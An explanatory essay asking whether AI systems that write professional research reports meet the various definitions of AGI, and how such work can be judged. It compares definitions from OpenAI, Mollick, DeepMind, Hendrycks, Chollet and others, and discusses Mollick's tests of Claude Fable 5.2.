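# Does AI that does professional research count as artificial general intelligence, and how can its work be judged?

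## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with broad abilities at or above some human level. Some computer scientists have argued since 2023 that AGI already exists. The argument now often rests on professional work. Someone gives an AI system an assignment that would take a trained professional days or weeks, the system returns a finished paper, proof, program or report, and the person concludes that the system is AGI.

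Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, described a social science paper by Anthropic's model Claude Fable in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026). Fable wrote the paper from a single prompt and one piece of feedback, and Mollick called it the most sophisticated he had yet seen from an AI. Fable 5.2 followed five months later and produced a business plan and a research paper on entrepreneurship. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), Mollick would have admired the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of term, and on a first reading he found the paper beyond what he expects of a second-year doctoral student. His own verdict in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) was "almost" AGI, which is more careful than the usual claim.

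The usual claim that an AI doing professional research is AGI combines three questions: what "AGI" means, what the system can do, and whether a particular piece of work shows that it can do it. People can agree on one of these and still disagree on the others, so it helps to ask them separately.

Whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on what the term means. After OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra might be AGI or close to it, the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, collected reactions from people in the field. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with large language models, systems that learn to predict the next word of a text, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks today's systems still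 fall short, because a truly intelligent one would not have to learn from the whole internet first. The two could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Musser adds that generality and level of ability vary independently, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate.

What a system can do is a question of fact, but answering it takes many attempts. The strongest public models of late 2026 can complete complex assignments over several days, and they do original research. Mowshowitz noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The models are less dependable than these results suggest. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that Astra can handle 12-hour tasks alone when the required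 success rate is 50 percent, but only 70-minute tasks when it is 80 percent.

The result offered as evidence must also demonstrate the ability being claimed. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that the model GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintains the list of those problems objected that this was a serious misreading, since the model had found solutions already in the literature, and OpenAI deleted the post. The episode showed skill at searching, which is useful but different from proving theorems. Ten months later, 虎嗅网 reports, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, this time with proofs that a computer can check step by step.

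### Where the word came from

People hoped for a machine that could do any human work before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers often date the forecast to 1965, when Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* was published, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources, dates it to 1960. By either date, the twenty years ended decades ago, and no such machine had been built.

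As Muehlhauser points out, Simon still expected people to keep plenty of work. He thought comparative advantage would decide who did what, so employers would automate the tasks at which machines were *relatively* best. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his example of computers that do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers. The share of bookkeepers among employees would then fall and the share of stenographers would rise, even though computers are faster at both jobs. On Simon's account, people could still have jobs even if machines could in principle do everything, so the fact that people still have jobs is weak evidence against a claim of AGI.

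The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it to mean AI that is at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a person in nearly any part of industrial or military work. Such systems would not have to be conscious. His examples of this work included organizing a mine or factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle.

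Almost nobody adopted the phrase, and a second group later coined it independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he asked friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

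The term "artificial general intelligence" was partly a criticism of AI research. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces its popularity to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to the old goal of general intelligence. IBM's program Deep Blue had already beaten Garry Kasparov at chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard the term as a put-down of everyone else's research. She also notes that some of that supposedly narrow work later helped to advance machine intelligence.

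Goertzel concedes that "general" is an awkward word, since every real system will solve some kinds of problems better than others. An AGI is therefore general over some range of problems, and anyone who uses the term has to specify that range.

### From all human work to work at a computer

That range has shrunk. Gubrud's included work in mines and cockpits. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky is often quoted as predicting in 1970 that a machine would be able to "grease a car" and "play office politics". Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied having said it, but the idea of such a machine persisted. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

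Physical work turned out to be harder to automate than cognitive work, as Simon had expected. He wrote in 1960 that engineers were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from duplicating the brain's problem solving, which he thought would take about ten years. This observation was later named Moravec's paradox: what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. According to Mitchell, the common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

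Mollick's definition of November 2026 is one of these narrow ones. It requires an AI that can match the majority of human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He acknowledges that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

A narrow definition is legitimate, and it is much easier to test than Gubrud's. But when someone establishes a claim in the narrow sense, the audience can mistake it for the wide one. This confusion is more likely with research reports than with most kinds of work, because everything from the reading to the writing can be done on a screen. Research reports are close to the best possible evidence for a claim in the narrow sense, but they are almost no evidence that a system could work in a mine or make coffee.

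### The vocabulary, with one example

Suppose that on Monday a manufacturer's chief executive asks the company's analyst for a short research report, due on Friday, on whether to buy a small rival that makes bicycle locks.

The request is a **task**, one bounded assignment. The analyst's **job** is the changing set of tasks, responsibilities and relationships the company pays her for. It includes finding out what is really worrying the chief executive, remembering that the same rival was for sale three years ago, dropping the report on Wednesday because something more urgent came up, and answering for the figures if the purchase goes badly.

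Her **work product** is what she hands over, in this case eight pages and a spreadsheet. A reader may not be able to tell from it whether she or a colleague found the decisive fact, or how many drafts she discarded. If an AI writes such a report and someone publishes it as evidence of what the system can do, the report is a **single-task demonstration**.

A **benchmark** replaces the one report with a fixed set of tasks, say two hundred requests of this sort, and a fixed method of scoring. This lets people compare systems and tell a lucky success from a regular one. But someone has to write down every task beforehand, so a benchmark would include the question about bicycle locks but probably not the conversation on Wednesday about whether it was the right question.

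When an AI writes the report, the model (the trained network that produces the text) is only one part of the system. According to *Ethan Mollick's guide to AI in the agentic era*, a summary by the blogger untest3d (2026), Mollick distinguishes models from apps, the interfaces through which people use them, and from harnesses. The **harness** is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It lets the model look up the rival's accounts, run the spreadsheet, keep notes and try again after a mistake, instead of writing about the lock maker only from what it absorbed in training. The model may also be able to divide the work among subagents, separate AI workers under the main one's direction. 新智元 describes how an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and the task of making a prototype operating system; more than 1,000 subagents spent eight days on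 it and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. Test scores depend on both the model and its setup. According to 虎嗅网, scores on the same set of problems differed by as much as 37 percentage points depending on the interface.

**Autonomy** is how far a system gets without a person choosing, correcting or completing its steps. If the analyst's manager picks the sources, catches an error in the valuation and rewrites the conclusion, the report is partly the manager's work. The same is true of a person who does these things for an AI. Mollick, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), saw the human role changing from someone "who fixes AI mistakes" to someone "who directs AI work". Directing is still a contribution, but it is harder to spot in the finished report than a corrected figure.

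A longer unsupervised run is not always better. OpenAI asked two generations of its models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking any questions and delivered a site. The newer one, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. An analyst can similarly lose a week by not asking whether the company wants to buy the whole rival or only its patents.

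**Jaggedness** is uneven ability, with expert performance on some tasks and performance well below human level on others that look no harder. An AI's report might contain a valuation that any expert would endorse but be eighty pages long when the chief executive wanted two. Mollick saw something similar after agents under Fable 5.2 built 328 three-dimensional worlds of very mixed quality in two days. He told them to stop adding worlds and polish the existing ones, and they set up an internal bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook to do it.

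Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* observes that human ability is uneven too; people overlook this because they take themselves as the standard. "Jagged" describes how uneven a system's abilities are but gives little information about how strong they are. In another passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, Mollick was already willing to see "Jagged AGI" in o3 and Gemini 2.5, two much weaker models than Fable 5.2, which now has the same label.

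### The steps of judgement

Anyone who reads an AI's report on the lock maker, and hears that it proves AGI, can take the claim apart as follows.

1. Choose a definition of AGI, and ask whether professional research could satisfy it at all.
2. Work out how much one finished report can prove.
3. Pick tasks that stand for the analyst's profession, including the ones that do not suit AI.
4. Decide which human analysts to compare the system with, and grade its work against theirs.
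5. Establish who did the work, with what harness and how much help.
6. Judge the report as research: whether it is right, whether it is new, and whether it was worth doing.
7. Ask whether success at many such tasks adds up to the analyst's job.
8. Fix the criterion before anyone knows the result.

Fixing the criterion is discussed last because it draws on everything above, but it has to be done first. Someone who picks the definition, the tasks and the pass mark after reading the report can reach almost any verdict.

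## Choosing a definition of AGI, and whether professional research meets it

In September 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition, test or threshold, so nobody could say what evidence would have proved them wrong.

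Supplying a definition afterwards does not settle much, because the well-known ones measure different things. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorted them by what each counts as an achievement, such as finishing tasks, replacing paid labour, having a certain profile of mental abilities, or learning efficiently. The paper then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. Definitions based on mental abilities or on learning did not support it, and under the economic ones it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date. The differences among them are more informative, since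 the same claim was tested under every definition.

### Definitions that count work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must meet every part of this definition to qualify. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give AGI less weight, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But people still argue from the charter's definition, and Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, counts it among the four most prominent.

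"Highly autonomous" excludes work that a person has to steer, so a report on the lock maker that needed a manager's corrections would not count, however good the final version was.

"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans, or whether the system has to do better on quality, speed or cost. Almost any AI can beat a randomly chosen adult at valuing a company, because most adults have never tried. Todd thinks this comparison is uninteresting, since employers hire specialists. On his reading, the definition is met when an employer would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, which is stricter than the charter's "most".

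"Economically valuable work" includes nursing, plumbing and driving as well as all desk work, so "most" is hard to reach with research alone. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60 percent of a country's wage bill pays for work at a computer, and that a system outperforms people on 75 percent of that work, measured by wages. It then covers 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, or 45 percent of the wage bill, which is less than half. To pass 50 percent without doing any physical work, it would have to outperform people on more than 83 percent of the computer work. If researchers earn 2 percent of all wages, outperforming all of them would add two percentage points to the system's share.

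The total also depends on whether the work is weighted by wages, tasks or occupations. Weighting by wages has a further problem because AI can change how much employers spend on different kinds of work. If a system makes some work very cheap, employers may spend less on it. That work would then make up a smaller share of the wage bill, and the same system would count as covering less of the economy than before. Anyone who uses the charter as a test should therefore take the weights from a fixed date.

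Mollick's definition avoids most of this, since it leaves out physical work and requires only that the AI match the majority of experts on the majority of intellectual computer tasks. The system in the example wins on three quarters of computer work, so it would probably pass, although it fails the charter's test. Read literally, the definition sets a fairly low bar, since an AI could meet it by beating 51 percent of experts at 51 percent of tasks. Mollick applies it more strictly. He gives Fable 5.2 only an "almost" because he still finds parts of many tasks where it falls well behind people. So he does not let a brilliant analysis make up for poor judgement elsewhere in the same assignment, though another reader of the definition might.

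Two older proposals show how much tests based on work can differ. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, suggested an employment test that measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs machines can do acceptably. "Acceptably" is a lower bar than "outperform", but Nilsson counted whole jobs, and research is only one of many. In 2003 Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered programs that encode specialists' knowledge, had proposed nearly the opposite. In his test, an expert asks two hidden parties, a leading practitioner in the expert's own field and a computer, for solutions, explanations and theories. The computer passes if the expert cannot reliably tell which is which.

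An AI that does excellent research in astrophysics is a strong candidate to pass Feigenbaum's test in that field. It would still have to defend its work under questioning, and a finished paper does not show that it can. Of the tests based on work, Feigenbaum's is the one that research comes closest to passing, but it has the least to do with generality. It tests expertise in one field, so a system could pass without being able to do anything else.

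### Definitions that measure breadth and ability

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out the performance thresholds. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The DeepMind researchers placed the language models of the time in the level below "Competent", called "Emerging". A system counts as a Competent AGI if it reaches the 50th percentile across most tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

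A research paper can show where a system falls on the performance axis for one kind of task. If the paper is better than what 90 percent of trained scientists would write, and the system can repeat that result, the system is Expert at research. The paper doesn't show where the system falls on the other axis, generality. *Levels of AGI* also has only two settings for generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of breadth instead. Their objection seems right for present systems. Fable 5.2 is much broader than AlphaGo, but it does physics and business planning well and some easier-looking tasks badly, so a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too coarse to describe it.

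Even people at DeepMind apply the scale differently. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with Competent AGI. The 2023 threshold was the median of *skilled* adults, which is a far higher bar than the median of all people for a task like writing a research paper. They judge current models superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". They add that a system at the level of human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and Mollick's AGI would be very close to that. A system can therefore exceed AGI as they use the term while falling just short of Mollick's definition.

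Another approach is to test mental abilities directly. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test results. From it they take ten broad abilities:

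- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

They divide each ability into narrower ones and describe tasks to measure them, many adapted from tests for people. The tasks include recalling the gist of a story after a delay, spotting what is missing from a picture, and keeping to a musical beat. Graders can use any suitable questions, so a company cannot pass by training its model on one published set. Each ability is worth 10 percent, and a total of 100 percent means AGI.

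GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 scored 57 percent in 2025. GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 for reading and writing and for mathematics, 9 for knowledge, 7 for reasoning, 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieval, and 3 for speed. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories, because neither could keep learning from its experience. Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores for only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relied on the 2025 figures. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score cannot be used for Fable 5.2 or Astra. When GPT-5.4 was current, Todd expected it to do better in a good harness, especially on memory, but strongly doubted that it would reach 100 percent.

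A research report on the lock maker might draw on seven of these abilities: knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, retrieval and, for the charts, vision. Full marks on all seven would bring the total to 70 percent. The report would provide no evidence about hearing or reaction time. It could also mislead about memory, because a harness that keeps notes for the model can hide that the model itself stores nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They include using very long inputs in place of memory and web search in place of accurate recall. These workarounds matter on this definition because its aim is to find out which abilities the system has, though they may not matter to someone who only wants a good report.

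Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the ten scores can hide a serious weakness. A system with 90 percent overall but zero for long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the scores are combined, using a family of averages controlled by an exponent *p*. The formula raises each ability's score, expressed as a fraction of full marks, to the power *p*, averages the ten results, and takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give weak abilities more influence, and as *p* approaches zero the result becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. GPT-5 gets 57 percent on the ordinary average, but its zero for memory storage makes its geometric mean zero.

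That is a harsh result for such a useful model, and choosing *p* is a matter of judgement. The argument for a low value is that the abilities depend on each other. A person with no long-term memory, for example, cannot make up for it by being excellent at algebra. This is less certain for machines, since a notebook in the harness makes up for some of the missing memory. But in an ordinary average, excellence at one ability fully offsets failure at another, and anyone who infers AGI from a superb paper is assuming the same thing.

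### Definitions that measure learning

In 2019, François Chollet, a computer scientist formerly at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. He rejects skill itself as the measure. If two systems produce equally good research reports, one after seeing ten examples and the other after a million, the first is much more intelligent by his measure.

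Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, therefore uses problems that should be unfamiliar. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes the original version, in which the solver sees a few examples of one pattern of coloured squares turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. People find this easy. The Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht, one of the test's critics, said "There's nothing about ARC that's general". Some systems could also solve the problems by brute force, generating many possible answers and selecting the one that fit best. When OpenAI's o3 made its big improvement on the test, a single problem cost about $30 in the efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in the other, even though the test is meant to measure efficiency. Astra has since come close to a perfect score on the third version in one of two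 setups, but the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, warns against treating even a saturated score as proof of AGI.

A finished research paper is weak evidence on this definition, however original it is, because it doesn't show how much training the system needed. A system would provide better evidence if it entered a field whose methods it didn't know, received what a new doctoral student receives, and soon did useful work. In an essay discussed below, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues dispute that learning efficiency should matter, arguing that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays no worse than one who needed a single year. This is right about chess strength but less convincing about general intelligence, because a slow learner is at a disadvantage when it has to learn a new game.

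The definition of AGI most favourable to research is the "artificial scientist". *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system has to choose what to work on, plan experiments worth doing, and carry them out. Bennett says this requires autonomy, agency, motives, the ability to learn cause and effect, and a balance between exploring to gain knowledge and using what it already knows. Efficiency with data and energy also matters.

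This is much more than writing papers. A system that turns a professor's question and dataset into a publishable analysis has not chosen the question and may not have run an experiment. Bennett also objects to attributing intelligence to software alone, because success depends on the program, the body or machine it runs in, and the surroundings, including the people who decide whether it succeeded. If Bennett is right, the claim that a model is an artificial scientist is incomplete without a description of the laboratory around it.

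### Is research enough?

The argument that research suffices for AGI does not need Bennett's definition. It goes roughly like this:

1. Professional research requires a person to read critically, plan, run experiments, and judge what the results mean.
2. An AI that does professional research must therefore have all of these abilities.
3. Anything that has all of them at a professional level is generally intelligent.

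Few other occupations combine as many kinds of work as scientific research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an AI scientist as a system that integrates existing knowledge, forms hypotheses, designs experiments, carries them out physically or by computation, interprets the results and revises its theories. Research might therefore be "AGI-complete", a term that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google applies to language in Musser's article. It means that a system that masters the task also gains a much wider range of abilities.

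The second step is a good inference about people. Someone who does excellent research can almost certainly also plan a holiday, learn a card game and notice that a colleague is annoyed, because people acquire their abilities in similar ways. The same inference is risky for a machine, which may reach the same result in a different way. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in language models. If abilities that are separable in people are not separable in a model, a model that does excellent research may also lack abilities that human researchers almost always have.

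*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a route of this kind, a "Scientist AI" that does research without being an agent. Given some data, it keeps a range of theories and a probability for each. It uses them to find informative experiments, predicts the outcomes under different theories, and updates the probabilities when the results come in. A separate check blocks dangerous or unethical experiments. The system would be deliberately narrow and have no goals of its own. If it can be built, much of research can be done without the motives and agency on Bennett's list, and step 2 fails.

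Chess is the usual precedent. Good chess players need foresight and concentration, so it was reasonable to think that a machine would need general intelligence to beat them. Then Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, and it could do nothing else. Musser writes that the field redrew the boundary between people and machines after chess, and again after Go. The revision after chess was justified, because people had learned that a machine can master the game without being able to do much else. Enthusiasts take these revisions as evidence that sceptics will always change the test unfairly once a machine passes it, and sceptics sometimes do.

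The Deep Blue precedent has limits, though. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and research often has neither. More importantly, Deep Blue was built for one game, while the models that now do research also write software, plan businesses and explain poems. Deep Blue's narrowness is therefore no reason to conclude that Fable 5.2 is narrow. The precedent shows only that evidence of breadth has to come from those other tasks, and the research paper adds to that evidence.

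Jaggedness is the more serious obstacle to step 3. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's results for Astra, including 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. The gap is not a precise measurement because the tests have different scales, but a person who could solve nearly all the mathematics problems would rarely have much trouble with the software. Todd allows for this pattern when he discusses AI that is "amazing at scientific research" and could transform the economy, yet cannot do most other jobs.

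*AGI is Here*, an essay published in February 2026, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 had reached "minimum viable AGI" because they could reason about new problems, plan, pursue goals and make a serious attempt at most tasks. One reader replied that "general" allows no exceptions, because "narrow AI" already means a system that can do some things as well as a person and not others. On this view, a system is narrow if there is even one computer task that a typical person can do and it cannot. A system that failed at one everyday task would therefore not be AGI, however much research it could do. This rule is clear but impractical, since somebody will always find an exception. Definitions that use the word "most" are more practical, and they require evidence from many kinds of work.

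### Is research necessary?

Most people cannot do professional research. If individual people are the standard of general intelligence, as they are for Hendrycks and colleagues, a machine should not have to do it to count as AGI. Their definition covers abilities that educated people commonly have and leaves out specialised professional know-how. They list "Recursive AI", a system that could do all AI research and development without human help, as a separate milestone that may come before or after AGI. Genewein and colleagues' median person is not a researcher either.

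Definitions based on work give the same answer for another reason. The charter and Nilsson's test compare a machine with the whole working population, including researchers, but a system can miss one profession and still do most work. A system that could replace accountants, lawyers, drivers and nurses but had never produced a new finding would meet OpenAI's definition. Research comes closer to being required only as "most" approaches "all". Todd quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who defines AGI as AI at least as good as people at "nearly all" cognitive things they do, and it would be odd to count research among the few exceptions.

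A better case for necessity concerns learning. Many people who cannot do research now could learn to, given years of training and a patient supervisor. Suppose an AI could do every job in the lock company but could not learn to investigate an open question, no matter how long anyone taught it. It would lack an ability that many ordinary people have, and on Chollet's view that would count against it. So the capacity to become a researcher may be necessary for AGI, even though being one is not. Only the definition of AGI as an artificial scientist makes research itself a condition.

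### The dispute in *Nature*

In the February 2026 *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. The four work in philosophy, computer science, data science and linguistics. Much of their argument consists of rejecting requirements that people do not impose on each other. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the essay, lists four of these requirements: being perfect, mastering every kind of task, thinking the way people do, and exceeding human ability.

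General intelligence does require breadth across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strength within them. Chen and colleagues look for this in three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes ordinary conversation; in a test at the same university, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time. The middle tier is expert performance, including solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. They considered the first two achieved and the third unnecessary, since hardly any humans have made such a discovery. On their view, research ability is therefore strong evidence of general intelligence but not a requirement for it. AI has since produced work in the top tier too. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof, found by OpenAI's system, that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations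 for fluid flow can break down in finite time.

Chen and colleagues' main argument is that we should judge machines' intelligence by what they say and do, as we do with other people, because we cannot look inside other people's heads. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to this rule in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argued that an enormous look-up table could in principle pair every possible typed question with a good answer, and nobody would call the table intelligent. In his view, we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know that they are human and presumably produce their answers somewhat as we do. He compares this to buying an apple. A glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not once you know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

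Maudlin is right that good output does not logically guarantee intelligence. But real models are not look-up tables, and a proof that nobody had written before could not have been in a table that people compiled. The look-up table example does not settle how much a real system's behaviour should raise our confidence that it is intelligent, which is what a reader of an AI's research paper wants to know.

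In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) also denies that the two cases are alike. Engineers designed language models and know the principle behind them, statistical prediction of text. Vannacci argues that this principle is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. Establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. This standard seems too demanding. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. The known principle probably also explains less than Vannacci supposes. Bergen, one of the four authors, says that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

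Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made a more empirical criticism in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that Chen and colleagues mistake success on tests for flexible competence in the world. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models often gave confident ratings anyway. This matters for research because much of a researcher's work is judging how far to trust weak evidence, and a set of correct final answers would not reveal the problem.

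Other parts of their case now look weak. They wrote that language models struggle with long assignments, but by November subagents under Fable 5.2 had spent eight days building an operating system. They discounted AI's solutions to open mathematical problems partly because some such problems stay open through obscurity, an objection that doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes. They also hold that economic definitions of AGI recently diluted an older idea about flexibility. However, the earliest known definition, which Gubrud gave in 1997, already included replacing people in industrial and military work.

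Several readers of Daily Nous found weaknesses in the essay's standard. Daniel Story pointed out that it first describes AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later treats the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, even though some cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues concede that present models do not set their own goals, and compare them to the oracle at Delphi, which could answer truly without ever starting a conversation. Will Conner thought this comparison inadequate, because a generally intelligent system might well have to form new goals when circumstances change. OpenAI's charter supports Conner on the definition of AGI, because it requires a system to be highly autonomous, and an oracle is not.

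Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls the essay's reasoning circular because engineers build language models to produce the signs of thought that the tests look for. He makes an exception for code, and that exception matters for professional work. Code either runs or does not, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same holds for a computer-checked proof. It holds less well for the report on the lock maker, because the company may not be able to tell a persuasive recommendation from a sound one until it has bought the business.

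This dispute over thought and understanding matters less to most of the definitions than its intensity suggests. The charter, Nilsson's test and *Levels of AGI* all concern what a system does, regardless of what happens inside it. The table shows what evidence each definition requires and how much of it an AI's research could provide.

| Definition | Evidence required | Could research work settle it? |
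|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better performance than people, with little help, across most paid work | No. Research is a small part of the wage bill |
| Mollick | Expert-level results on most intellectual tasks done at a computer | Not alone. It is strong evidence for one group of tasks |
| Nilsson's employment test | The share of human jobs that machines do acceptably | No. It could add one occupation |
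| Feigenbaum's expert test | An expert's questioning that fails to separate the machine from a leading practitioner | Nearly, for one field, if the system can also defend the work |
| DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* | A percentile among skilled adults, over most cognitive tasks | It can settle the level for research, but not the breadth |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Scores on ten mental abilities | No. Hearing, speed and long-term memory need separate tests |
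| Chollet | How quickly a system learns unfamiliar skills, given its knowledge and practice | Only with a record of what it had learned before |
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Choosing, planning and carrying out useful experiments, and adapting as generally as a scientist | Yes, if it covers the whole process in varied settings; a paper alone is too little |
| Chen and colleagues | Strong performance in several domains, judged by behaviour | It helps, but they also want other domains and do not require breakthroughs |

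## What one finished piece of work can prove

Most definitions in the table concern what a system does across many tasks, but a finished piece of work is evidence about something narrower. If an AI hands in a good report on the lock maker, that proves an AI can produce such a report. It doesn't prove that the AI would do as well on the next forty companies, which is what an employer who wants professional work cares about.

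Saying that someone "can" do a task may mean that they have done it once or that they can do it reliably. When people say that a surgeon can remove an appendix, they mean that she would do it safely tomorrow, not just that she once managed it. Human professionals who have done a task well once can usually do it again. An analyst who turns in one excellent report probably has the training to write another, and she is unlikely to have written nine bad ones the same week and thrown them away, whereas an AI might well have done so. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that generating a paper automatically costs little, so a developer can submit many to conferences, report the acceptances and never mention the failures.

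### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

Mollick's November essay is a good case because he described the shortcomings as well as the successes. He used Fable 5.2 before its public release and first asked it for "the most impressive thing" he could share with his readers. It made a video entirely out of code, with no further instructions. He then gave it challenges from several other fields.

In one hardware project, Mollick asked Fable to turn his tiny USB keyboard, which has a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable learned how the lights and knob worked by studying the source code of the keyboard's two control apps, then wrote six games, including one in which the player cracks a safe. The games worked on the first try, without any feedback. Mollick judged them himself and mentioned no faults.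 He found them fun, which is an opinion, but anyone can check whether a game responds to the knob.

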